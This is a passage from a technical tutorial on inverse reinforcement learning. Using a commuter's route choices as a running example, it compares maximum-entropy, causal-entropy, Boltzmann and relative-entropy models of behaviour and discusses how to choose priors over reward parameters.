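The estimate $\theta = \ln 8$ assumes that the commuter compares whole routes, that nothing on the way happens by chance, and that an indifferent commuter would take each of the three routes equally often. Other models drop one or more of these assumptions, and some give a different $\theta$ for the same ten trips.

### Causal entropy, for environments with chance

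Suppose the commuter must choose between two other roads. The main road always has a reward of 1. The lane has a level crossing, and its reward is 2 if the barrier is up and 0 if it is down, each with probability one half. Both roads have an average reward of 1, so a driver who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either.

The 2008 formula favours the lane. When transitions are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its transitions. They derived this form by assuming that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same however the chance events turn out. The main road then has a weight of $e^1 \approx 2.72$, while the lane has a weight of $\tfrac12 e^2 \approx 3.69$ with the barrier up and $\tfrac12 e^0 = 0.5$ with it down. The lane's share of the total is $4.19/6.91 \approx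 0.61$. Tripling every reward keeps the two averages equal but raises that share to 0.91.

The lane with the barrier up has a probability of 0.53 on its own. No driver could achieve this, because even someone who took the lane every day would find the barrier up only half the time. Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the transition probabilities into the exponent, where they act as a penalty. A path that needs a lucky outcome of probability $p$ loses $\log(1/p)$ units of reward, as if the agent could choose the outcome by accepting that loss. For a coin flip, the loss is only 0.69. In their example, an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step path, or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a state worth −100 the other half. If the agent discounts the future heavily enough, the formula favours the shortcut.

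Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed this fault by maximising a different entropy. Causal entropy counts only the randomness of the actions, each conditioned on what has happened so far:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The entropy of a whole path is this quantity plus the entropy of the environment's transitions, so maximising it rewards an agent for taking actions with uncertain outcomes. An agent who maximised average reward plus whole-path entropy would take the lane two thirds of the time. A model of the driver's choice must also condition only on the past, because the driver learns whether the barrier is down only after choosing the lane.

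The derivation starts in the same way as for paths. Among the policies whose feature expectations match the expert's, find the one with the highest causal entropy. The multipliers for the feature constraints again serve as the reward weights $\theta$, and for a given $\theta$ the policy has to maximise expected reward plus causal entropy. One can solve this backward from the last decision, where the agent chooses probabilities to maximise

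$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big[r(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

subject to their summing to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives $r(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s) - 1 + \lambda = 0$, so $\pi(a \mid s)$ is proportional to $e^{r(s,a)}$. After normalisation, the square bracket equals $\log \sum_a e^{r(s,a)}$ for every action, and this is the value of the state. One decision earlier, an action is worth its own reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Call this sum $Q$. The problem then has the same form as before, with $Q$ in place of $r$, and repeating the step back to the start gives

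$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a),$$

with the policy $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$.

These are the soft Bellman equations. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials acts as a soft maximum. For the values 5 and 1 it is 5.02, barely more than the larger value, while for two values of 1 it is 1.69. Replacing the soft maximum with an ordinary one gives the standard algorithm for finding an optimal policy, as the 2010 paper points out. $Q$ is 1 for both roads, so the expert takes the lane with probability 0.50.

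The backward pass of the 2008 algorithm is nearly the same recursion, with $V = \log Z_s$ and $Q = \log Z_{s,a}$, but it averages the exponentials $e^{V}$ over the possible next states, whereas the causal model averages the values themselves. High values dominate an average of exponentials, so the 2008 algorithm gives the lane a $Q$ of 1.43, while the causal model gives it 1. The two recursions agree when transitions are deterministic, so the estimate for the original three routes is still $\ln 8$.

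The fault distorts inferred rewards as well as predictions. Suppose the commuter takes the lane on 5 mornings out of 10, and let a single weight $\theta$ multiply all the rewards. Under the causal model, the two roads are equally probable whatever $\theta$ is, so the trips carry no information about $\theta$. The 2008 formula gives the lane a probability above one half for every $\theta$ except 0, so $\theta = 0$ fits the trips best. An observer using the formula would conclude that the commuter doesn't care about the rewards.

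The gradient for fitting the causal model is again the observed feature counts minus the expected ones, but the expected counts now come from the soft Bellman policy. The 2010 paper shows that this fitting problem is convex. It is equivalent to maximum likelihood only if chance events occur as often in the demonstrations as the model implies, which Gleave and Toyer call a reasonable approximation for large data sets.

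It can fail badly on small data sets. If the barrier happened to be up on 4 of the 5 lane trips, the average reward over the ten mornings would be 1.3. Every policy has an expected reward of 1, so no $\theta$ could match the data, and the gradient would push $\theta$ up forever. To fix this, one can compute the expert's feature counts from the observed choices and the model's transition probabilities, which is the case the 2010 proof covers.

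Gleave and Toyer show that matching discounted feature counts corresponds to a likelihood in which the log-probability of the action at step $t$ is weighted by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a choice ten steps after the first has about a third of its weight. The weighted likelihood is no longer a normalised probability distribution, so an analyst who plans to apply Bayes' theorem should use the unweighted action probabilities.

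Besides treating gambles better, maximising causal entropy has a guarantee about prediction, which the 2010 paper provides. The guarantee concerns a forecaster who must give a probability to each action, knowing only the past, the transition probabilities and the expert's feature expectations. The forecaster's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the action that the expert then takes, and an adversary chooses the expert's policy from all those that match the feature expectations. The maximum-causal-entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case penalty. At the commuter's fork, for instance, a forecaster who puts 99 percent on the north route receives a large penalty if the commuter always goes south, while even odds limit the penalty. The guarantee is a good reason to use the model for cautious forecasts, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

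Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2010 causal model on a simulated helicopter with random, linear dynamics. They generated five imperfect attempts at hovering, each 100 steps long, by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions, and then inferred the cost function. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The controller built from the causal model's cost function did better than the demonstrations. But the test favoured the causal model, because an optimal controller with added noise is close to the kind of expert the model assumes.

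*Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) infers controllers for chemical reactors from plant records. It still uses the older formula, which defines the expert's path distribution as exponentiated reward times transition probabilities. It then shows that the policy whose paths come closest to this distribution maximises reward plus action entropy. The transition probabilities cancel because a policy cannot change them. This makes the policy causal, so in the level-crossing example it would take the lane half the time. However, the paper's likelihood for learning the reward still contains the 2008 partition function.

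Causal entropy is therefore the safer choice whenever chance affects the rewards, and it is no worse when chance doesn't affect them, but it requires the transition probabilities. Gleave and Toyer note that guided cost learning is well founded only for deterministic environments, and that many of the main results for adversarial IRL, a popular successor, also hold only in those environments. Someone who uses these methods because the dynamics are unknown may reintroduce the preference for gambles.

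### Boltzmann choice at each step

Bayesian IRL began with a simpler model of the expert. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the better an action is in the long run, the more likely the expert is to take it:

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_\theta(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_\theta(s,a')\big)}.$$

This is a Boltzmann distribution. $Q^*_\theta$ is the optimal Q-function for the reward $r_\theta$, so it measures the value of an action if the expert acts optimally afterwards. The rationality parameter $\beta$ expresses confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, and we can leave it at 1 for now. The model is slightly odd because the expert may make a mistake at any step but evaluates each action as if it will make no more mistakes.

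The denominator depends on $\theta$, so it must be kept when comparing two rewards. Ramachandran and Amir absorb it into a constant and leave it out when their algorithm compares rewards, but anyone copying the method should keep it. Without the denominator, the likelihood of the commuter's ten trips would be $e^{8\theta}$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ increases.

At the fork, both routes have a reward of 0, so the ring road has a $Q^*$ of 0 at home and the bridge has a $Q^*$ of $\theta$. The expert takes the bridge with probability $e^\theta/(e^\theta + 1)$. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives $\theta = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, well below the earlier 2.08.

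The estimate is lower because the ring road now counts as one option at the first junction instead of two routes. Both this model and the causal model give a probability to each action, but they assign different values to having a choice later. The causal model takes a soft maximum over the fork's two routes, which is $\ln 2$ and makes the ring road more attractive at home, while this model takes an ordinary maximum, which is 0.

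Ziebart and colleagues criticised the action-level model in 2008 because its routes compete only with others at the same junction, not with routes that branched off earlier. When three routes have the same reward and two of them share their first stretch, the model gives the separate route a probability of 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. Researchers who study models for labelling sequences, such as the words of a sentence, call this problem label bias.

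The bias can make preferences seem to depend on the direction of travel. On the way home, the commuter chooses between the bridge, the north route and the south route all at once, because each leaves work by a separate road. If the commuter takes the bridge on 8 evenings out of 10, the model gives $\theta = \ln 8$, whereas the same record in the mornings gave $\ln 4$. A less rewarding route can even be the most probable. If the north and south routes each have a reward of 0.5 and the bridge has 0, then in the morning the bridge has a probability of 0.38 and each of the better routes only 0.31.

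But perhaps people do choose step by step. A visitor who follows road signs first picks the ring road or the bridge, and thinks about the fork only on reaching it. If this visitor has no preferences, the correct prediction is 50, 25 and 25 percent, and the path-level model is biased.

The path-level model's predictions also depend on how routes are counted. Suppose a new edition of the map lists the two carriageways of the north route as separate routes. The predicted probability that an indifferent commuter takes the bridge falls from one third to one quarter, though the roads have not changed. Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem, after an example in which a model wrongly predicts that painting half of a city's buses a different colour will attract people out of their cars.

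The commuter's ten trips cannot distinguish between the models, because each fits them with the same probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A change to the roads could. If the south route closes for repairs, the path-level model with $\theta = \ln 8$ predicts that the bridge's share will rise to 0.89, while the action-level model with $\theta = \ln 4$ predicts that it will stay at 0.80. A more general test is whether drivers favour directions that keep more equally good routes open. In the Pittsburgh taxi study, the path-level model performed better, though only slightly better at predicting the most likely route, and taxi drivers know their city well enough to plan whole trips.

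The action-level model suits experts who decide locally. It also suits scattered observations of states and actions, because it doesn't need complete trajectories. Because $Q^*$ averages over outcomes, the model handles chance correctly and gives the lane with the level crossing a probability of 0.50. Its main drawback is computational, because $Q^*$ contains a maximum over policies and the log-likelihood is therefore not generally concave in $\theta$. Ramachandran and Amir warn that the posterior typically has several peaks.

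### A reference distribution for behaviour

An indifferent commuter takes the bridge a third of the time in the path-level model and half the time in the action-level model. Neither number comes from data. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the analyst choose it. They start from a reference distribution over paths, $p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$, which describes behaviour under some baseline policy, and look for the distribution closest to it that matches the expert's feature counts. The measure of closeness is relative entropy,

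$$\sum_\tau p(\tau) \log \frac{p(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The same steps with Lagrange multipliers as in the 2008 derivation lead to

$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, \exp(\theta^\top f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}.$$

If all paths are equally probable under the reference distribution, this is the 2008 formula again.

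For the commuter, let $b$ be the share of bridge trips in the reference distribution. Solving for the $\theta$ that gives a share of 0.8 yields

$$\theta = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

| Reference share of bridge trips, $b$ | Inferred $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| 1/3 (each route equally likely) | 2.08 |
| 1/2 (each turn equally likely at every junction) | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.81 |

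A reference driver who turns at random at every junction therefore gives the action-level answer. In this example, the argument over label bias is about what an indifferent person would do. In the last row, a commuter who crosses the bridge on 8 mornings out of 10 apparently dislikes it. This makes sense if 90 percent of people in the town take the bridge, because $\theta$ then measures how this commuter differs from the rest.

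The reference distribution, which can represent habit or custom, works as a prior over behaviour. The odds between two paths equal their odds under the reference multiplied by the exponential of their difference in reward, just as posterior odds equal prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. A path with zero probability under the reference still has zero probability, however high its reward, so the reference must give some probability to everything the expert might do.

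Unlike a prior over $\theta$, the reference distribution keeps its influence as demonstrations accumulate, because it is part of the likelihood. After ten thousand trips with the same 80 percent share, the formula still subtracts the same $\ln\frac{b}{1-b}$. The reference also fixes what a reward of zero means, so an analyst needs to report it along with $\theta$ for the estimate to be interpretable.

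Boularias and colleagues wanted to infer rewards without a model of the environment. They estimate the expected feature counts by importance sampling, using trajectories from any convenient policy. The unknown transition probabilities occur in both the reference and the sampling distribution, so they cancel. The method also allows the feature counts to differ from the expert's by up to a small tolerance, which amounts to a penalty on the absolute value of each reward weight.

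Boularias and colleagues tested relative-entropy IRL on a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states and on a 50-by-50 grid where actions succeed 70 percent of the time, with ten demonstrations in each. On the racetrack, both their method and maximum-entropy IRL with a learned transition model came close to the expert's performance. They made the racetrack task easier for maximum-entropy IRL by giving it the list of possible next states, so it only had to learn the probability that an action succeeds. On the grid, its learned model was inaccurate and it missed the reward at the goal, while relative-entropy IRL found a reward similar to the expert's with only ten sampled trajectories. These results support learning without a transition model, but they don't show which reference distribution to choose, because the experiments only compared algorithms.

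The solution also has the 2008 formula's problem with chance. The reference includes the environment's transitions, and the exponentiated reward makes lucky outcomes more probable than the environment allows. With a baseline policy that picks the main road and the lane equally often, the lane again gets a probability of 0.61. A reference distribution is most useful when there is real information about ordinary behaviour, such as traffic counts, and when chance has little effect on the rewards.

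### The rationality parameter

The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the expert favours better actions. When $\beta$ is 0, every action is equally probable, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. Ramachandran and Amir point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies every Q-value by the same constant. The choice probabilities depend only on $\beta Q^*$, so choices can determine only the product of $\beta$ and the reward. In the action-level model, the estimate from the commuter's trips is $\beta\theta = 1.39$. A $\beta$ of 1 with $\theta = 1.39$ fits the trips as well as a $\beta$ of 2 with $\theta = 0.69$, and observing more trips would not distinguish between them.

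The maximum-entropy models have the same ambiguity, but it is harder to see because they usually omit $\beta$. The 2010 paper on causal entropy notes that the relative sizes of the action values control how random the policy is.

This makes it risky to compare fitted weights between people. Suppose a second commuter takes the bridge on 6 mornings out of 10, which gives $\beta\theta = 0.41$. This commuter may like the bridge less than the first does, or may like it just as much but choose more carelessly. Ratios of one person's weights are safer, because $\beta$ cancels. Suppose the model also has a feature for minutes saved, and a commuter's fitted weights are 1.39 for the bridge and 0.28 per minute. The bridge is then worth about five minutes to that commuter at any value of $\beta$. Converting the Pittsburgh drivers' weights into seconds relied on the same cancellation.

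The easiest way to deal with $\beta$ is to fix it, usually at 1. Lin and colleagues do so implicitly when they add the policy's entropy to the reward without a coefficient. For maximum-likelihood forecasts, this is only a choice of units, provided that the expert is equally consistent in the new situation. The chosen value matters once there is a prior over $\theta$. If the prior makes values of $\theta$ above 1 very unlikely, then setting $\beta = 1$ implies that the bridge share is very unlikely to exceed 73 percent, while setting $\beta = 5$ allows shares of up to 99 percent.

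Estimating $\beta$ requires something outside the choices that sets the scale of the reward, such as money. Suppose the commuter's reward is in dollars, the bridge becomes one dollar more expensive, and its share falls from 80 to 60 percent. The log odds drop from 1.39 to 0.41, so $\beta$ is about 0.98 per dollar, and before the increase the bridge was worth about $1.41 more to the commuter than the ring road. Without the price change or some other reward of known size, any estimate of $\beta$ comes from the prior.

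Using a single $\beta$ also means assuming that every demonstration is equally reliable. In *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (2014), Zheng, Liu and Ni give each action its own $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and infer it along with the reward. Their prior puts most values close to 1 but allows a few near 0. To get this shape, they write $\beta = e^{-u^2}$ and give $u$ a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The algorithm alternates between estimating how reliable each action is under the current reward and re-estimating the reward with less weight on unreliable actions. Because most values of $\beta$ are close to 1, the prior also sets the scale of the reward.

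In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, $\beta$ averaged 0.1 in 10 percent of the trajectories and 0.9 in the rest. With one $\beta$ per trajectory, their method recovered the rewards more accurately than both Bayesian IRL with $\beta$ fixed at 1 and a version with a Gaussian prior on $u$. The simulated noise was exactly the sparse kind that the prior describes, so these results are little evidence of how the method handles other kinds. They also tested the method on over 3,000 taxi trajectories from about 500 road segments in Shenzhen. About 10 percent of the trips in the training set were without passengers or were obvious detours. The method gave higher probabilities to withheld passenger trips than either alternative did.

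A low $\beta$ can be hard to interpret because a model with only one intention will tend to treat behaviour that serves a second intention as noise. In the Shenzhen data, a taxi driver without a passenger is looking for a fare, and may be doing so very well, but the model assigns the trip a low $\beta$ because the trip doesn't fit the reward for reaching a destination quickly. The commuter's two mornings on the ring road could likewise be lapses or school runs.

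$\beta$ could plausibly vary by state, since a driver may be consistent near home and hesitant at unfamiliar junctions. But if every state has its own unrestricted $\beta$, a choice between two actions shows only which one has the higher value, because adjusting $\beta$ can make any size of difference between them fit the same behaviour. The analyst can then no longer infer the strength of preferences, which was the advantage of a probabilistic model over strict optimality. An analyst who wants $\beta$ to vary therefore needs to restrict it, for example by using one value for familiar junctions and another for unfamiliar ones. No value of $\beta$ can represent a systematic error, such as always underestimating the traffic on the bridge, because changing $\beta$ only makes choices more or less random.

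### The same ten trips under each model

All the estimates below are for 8 bridge trips out of 10. The last column gives the probability of taking the lane with the level crossing instead of the main road. It uses the original rewards, and any reference distribution gives the two roads equal probability.

| Model | Assumption about the expert | Bridge share at $\theta = 0$ | Inferred $\theta$ | Probability of the lane |
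|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-level maximum entropy, 2008 form | Compares whole routes; lucky outcomes gain probability | 1/3 | 2.08 | 0.61 |
| Causal entropy | Chooses step by step, values later options, takes the odds as given | 1/3 | 2.08 | 0.50 |
| Action-level Boltzmann, $\beta = 1$ | Chooses step by step, as if all later choices will be optimal | 1/2 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Action-level Boltzmann, $\beta = 2$ | The same, with twice the sensitivity to reward | 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
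| Relative entropy, 60% bridge reference | Departs from customary behaviour as reward dictates; lucky outcomes gain probability | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

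## Choosing a prior over reward parameters

Every estimate of $\theta$ so far, including the 2.08 from the path-level maximum-entropy model, has come from a likelihood alone. A prior over the reward parameters matters most when there are few trips or when several rewards explain them equally well.

### The standard choices

Ramachandran and Amir listed the usual candidates for the prior in 2007. They defined them over the reward $R(s)$ of each state, but the same formulas work for feature weights. With no other information, they treat the states' rewards as independent and identically distributed, so the analyst only has to choose one distribution.

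A uniform distribution between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ suits someone who knows only the range of the rewards. For anyone unwilling to name a range, Ramachandran and Amir suggest giving every real number a density of 1. This prior is "improper" because its total probability is infinite. After 8 bridge trips out of 10, the posterior is still a probability distribution, since the likelihood falls towards zero on both sides of its peak. After 10 out of 10, the likelihood never falls as $\theta$ grows, so the posterior also has infinite area and is not a probability distribution. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) rejects the improper prior for a similar reason. The set of rewards that explain a given policy is unbounded, so averages over it diverge.

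Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero for the many problems in which most states have negligible reward. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails, so it better fits a belief that a few rewards are large. With both scales set to 1, the Laplace density at a reward of 4 is about 70 times the Gaussian density.

Anyone copying the Laplace formula from the 2007 paper should correct it first. It reads

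$$P(R(s)=r) = \frac{1}{2\sigma}\, e^{-|r|/2\sigma},$$

which integrates to 2. Either the constant should be $1/4\sigma$ or the exponent should be $-|r|/\sigma$. A wrong constant cancels when one compares two rewards, but the exponent does not. Someone who enters $\sigma = 1$ and expects a Laplace distribution of scale 1 gets one of scale 2.

For planning problems, in which an agent heads for a goal, Ramachandran and Amir expect most states to have low or negative rewards and a few to have high ones. They propose a Beta distribution with density $1/\sqrt{x(1-x)}$, where $x = r/R_{\max}$. This formula also omits the normalizing constant, $1/(\pi R_{\max})$, but a larger problem is that the distribution doesn't match their expectation. It is symmetric, with about 20 percent of the probability in each of the top and bottom tenths of the range, so high rewards are as likely as low ones. It also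 excludes negative rewards. An asymmetric Beta with density proportional to $x^{-0.9}(1-x)^{-0.1}$ comes closer, since its average reward is a tenth of the maximum. Both versions have infinite density at the ends of the range whatever the data, so they are unsuitable for MAP estimation.

Zero-centred priors remain common. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) draws its reward weights from a standard Gaussian. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) centres its Gaussian on zero because assuming no reward in a state with little data is generally safer than assuming an incentive in a state that nobody can reach.

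*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), which infers rewards that depend on history, started with a uniform prior and then switched to one that favours zero. Each transition has a prior probability $p_r$ of carrying no reward, and the other possible values share the rest equally. If $p_r$ is 0.9 and there are five possible values, including zero, each additional non-zero reward makes the reward function 36 times less probable under the prior, so each one needs strong support from the data.

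### The commuter's trips with a prior

To find the MAP estimate, add the logarithm of the prior to the log-likelihood and set the derivative to zero. Suppose the commuter takes the bridge on $n$ of $N$ trips, and let $p(\theta) = e^\theta/(e^\theta+2)$ be the probability of the bridge. A standard Gaussian prior gives

$$n - N p(\theta) - \theta = 0,$$

and for positive $\theta$ a Laplace prior of scale 1 gives

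$$n - N p(\theta) - 1 = 0.$$

| Bridge trips | No prior | Standard Gaussian | Laplace, scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 2.08 | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| 80 of 100 | 2.08 | 1.96 | 2.02 |
| 10 of 10 | No finite maximum | 2.05 | 2.89 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0 |

The Laplace prior has the same effect as removing one bridge trip from the count and keeping the total. With 8 trips out of 10, the fitted model predicts 7. The Gaussian pull is proportional to $\theta$, so it is stronger than the Laplace pull above 1 and weaker below. (With the scale of 2 that the misprinted formula implies, the Laplace estimate for 8 trips out of 10 would be 1.79 instead of 1.54.)

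Four trips out of 10 is close to the 3.3 that the model predicts for an indifferent commuter. The difference is less than the one trip that the Laplace prior removes, so the estimate is exactly zero. With many features, this prior leaves most weights at zero and keeps those with clear evidence, while a Gaussian prior shrinks all of them.

Ten times as many trips give the data ten times the weight and leave the prior's weight unchanged, so the Gaussian estimate rises from 1.37 to 1.96 for the same 80 percent share. When the commuter takes the bridge every time, the prior has far more influence. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1 would raise the estimate from 2.05 to 3.81, and ten bridge trips provide little evidence against either value.

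### Penalties as priors

Many IRL programs have no explicit prior but include a penalty that keeps the weights small, which is mathematically equivalent to a prior. The logarithm of a Gaussian density with standard deviation $\sigma$ is $-\theta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant, so maximising the log-likelihood minus an L2 penalty $\lambda\theta^2$ gives the MAP estimate for a Gaussian prior with $\sigma^2 = 1/(2\lambda)$. An L1 penalty, $\lambda|\theta|$, corresponds to a Laplace prior of scale $1/\lambda$. The tolerance on feature counts in relative-entropy IRL acts as an L1 penalty, so it is equivalent to a Laplace prior. Plain maximum entropy has no penalty and is MAP estimation with a uniform prior.

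The strength of the prior depends on whether a program penalises the total log-likelihood or the average per trip. If a fixed penalty is applied to the average, the prior gets stronger as the data accumulate, which the analyst probably did not intend. With ten trips, a penalty of $0.05\,\theta^2$ on the average is equivalent to a standard Gaussian prior. With a hundred, the same penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian with a variance of 0.1, so the commuter's estimate stays at 1.37 instead of rising to 1.96.

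Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this translation to several earlier algorithms. They replaced the likelihood with $\exp(\beta f)$, where $f$ scores how well a reward fits the demonstrations, and matched each algorithm to a score and a prior. These algorithms include MWAL, a game-theoretic method by Syed and Schapire, and policy matching, a method by Neu and Szepesvári that fits the expert's action frequencies directly.

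| Algorithm | Score $f$ | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from sampled trajectories | Value of the demonstrations minus the optimal value | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same difference, to the power 1 or 2 | Gaussian |
| MWAL | The learned policy's lead over the expert on its worst feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared gap between learned and observed action frequencies | Uniform |
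| Maximum entropy | Log-probability of the demonstrations | Uniform |

Ng and Russell proposed more than one algorithm. Ramachandran and Amir matched a Laplace prior to the one for a fully known policy, which includes an L1 penalty on the rewards, so the entry for Ng and Russell only seems to contradict that match.

The translation helps show what each method assumes, but it is partly formal, because only the maximum-entropy score is the logarithm of a real probability of behaviour. The value-based scores also fail to rule out the all-zero reward, and the priors don't fix this. No policy does better than the optimal one, so apart from sampling error the first score cannot exceed zero, and the all-zero reward reaches that maximum. That reward ties for the best total score under a uniform prior and is the unique best under a Gaussian centred on zero. The full version of maximum margin planning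 avoids this problem because its loss function requires the expert's path to beat the alternatives by a margin.

Unlike an ordinary penalty, a prior can also be centred on a value other than zero. Choi and Kim simulated a car race with 3,150 states and five reward weights. They assumed the analyst knows that the driver wants to reach the goal but knows nothing about the driver's attitude to speed or to leaving the track. So they centred the Gaussian prior on the goal weight on 1 and the other four priors on 0, all with a variance of 1.

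For a driver whose true weights were 1 for the goal and 0.1 for high speed, the MAP estimates averaged 1.00 and 0.29 over ten sets of demonstrations. The goal weight stayed at its prior mean, which happened to be the true value, so the prior set the scale of the reward. The demonstrations had to determine the preference for speed relative to that scale, and the estimate was almost three times the true value. Even so, the policy based on these estimates reached the goal in about 25 steps, compared with 20 for the expert.

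In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to output an approximate posterior instead of a single estimate. They minimise the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions plus a penalty for how far the approximate posterior differs from a Gaussian or Gaussian-process prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In continuous environments they can compute this penalty only at sampled states, so they recommend adding states that the expert never visited. Otherwise, the prior has no effect where it is most needed.

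### Priors that link the rewards of different states

Independent priors do not account for the fact that similar situations usually have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate this with adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure, and avoids guards and traps. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has a key and whether a door is locked. States that differ in only one fact are neighbours, and their rewards are often related. For example, once the agent has picked up the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked.

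To represent this, they borrow the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours:

$$P(R) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-J\sum_{(s,s')} R(s)R(s') - H\sum_s R(s)\Big).$$

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states, and $H$ shifts all the rewards up or down. Because of the minus sign in front of $J$, a positive $J$ favours different rewards in neighbouring states, which is the opposite of the usual physics convention. Suppose two neighbouring states can each have a reward of 1 or −1, and $H$ is 0. With $J = 0.5$, a mismatched pair is $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as a matching one. An analyst who wants neighbours to have similar rewards therefore needs a negative $J$, and must also bound the rewards, since otherwise the formula makes ever larger ones ever more probable.

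Ramachandran and Amir generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a common-sense knowledge base, then compared the Ising prior with independent uniform and Gaussian priors. They report that the Ising prior recovered the true rewards significantly better in games of 10 to 1,000 states. They present the result as a graph and do not give the values of $J$ and $H$. Both alternatives treat the states as unrelated, so the experiment supports linking neighbouring states, but not specifically through the Ising form.

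Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, developed a more flexible way to link rewards. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. The analyst specifies it through a kernel, a formula for the covariance between the rewards of two states with features $x$ and $x'$:

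$$k(x,x') = v \exp\Big(-\tfrac12 \sum_k \lambda_k (x_k - x'_k)^2\Big).$$

Here $v$ is the overall variance of the rewards and $\lambda_k$ is the relevance of feature $k$. If two roads differ by one unit on a feature with $\lambda_k = 1$ and agree on everything else, their rewards have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 if they differ by three units. A feature with $\lambda_k = 0$ has no influence. The reward can therefore be any smooth function of the features, whereas a weighted sum has to change at a constant rate.

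The method estimates the relevances along with the rewards. If $u$ is the vector of rewards at a set of reference states and $K$ is the matrix of their covariances, the log prior contains

$$-\tfrac12 u^\top K^{-1} u - \tfrac12 \log |K|.$$

The quadratic term penalises rewards that differ between states the kernel treats as similar. The other term penalises kernels that allow the rewards to vary freely, so a feature becomes relevant only if it explains the behaviour well enough. But as all the relevances approach zero, $K$ becomes singular and the expression can grow without limit. Levine and colleagues prevent this with a further prior on the kernel's parameters, and add a penalty that favours few relevant features. Inverting $K$ takes time proportional to the cube of the number of reference states, so in large problems they use only a subset of the states.

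They tested the method on a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects. The reward was positive within 3 cells of one colour and 2 cells of another, negative near the first colour only, and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more short demonstrations, the Gaussian-process method consistently learned rewards whose policies did as well as those for the true reward, including on new grids. Maximum entropy with a linear reward did worse. A Laplace prior improved its results, but a linear reward cannot express a combination of two colours. The two methods therefore differ in both the prior and the class of rewards it covers, so only the improvement from the Laplace prior isolates the effect of a prior.

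An analyst who wants readable features can put a prior on the features. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build composite features by joining simple conditions with "and" and "not". Their prior, the Indian buffet process, doesn't fix the number of composite features in advance. Each simple condition joins an existing composite feature with a probability that depends on how many earlier conditions have joined it, and sometimes starts new composite features.

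On a similar grid task, this method found four composite features, two of which were exactly the conditions in the true reward. It matched the Gaussian-process method when the expert was optimal and beat it when 20 percent of the expert's choices were random. Choi and Kim suspect the advantage came from their likelihood, the action-level Boltzmann model, so it may be weak evidence about the prior.

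### Priors shared by several demonstrators

An analyst with records of many people's behaviour can learn the prior from the data. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) uses a hierarchical model in which each demonstrator has a separate reward function drawn from a common distribution. That distribution is unknown and has its own prior, so each demonstrator's behaviour provides some evidence about the others' rewards.

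Suppose an office has 50 commuters whose values of $\theta$ cluster around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new colleague takes the bridge on 2 of the first 5 mornings. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the colleague's $\theta$ is 0.29. A standard Gaussian prior lowers it to 0.16, while a Gaussian prior that matches the office raises it to 1.61. The last estimate is sensible if the colleague took the ring road on the other three mornings by chance, but poor if the colleague has a child at the school there. Using a shared prior assumes that the new person resembles the others, and deciding which demonstrators belong together requires an intention prior.

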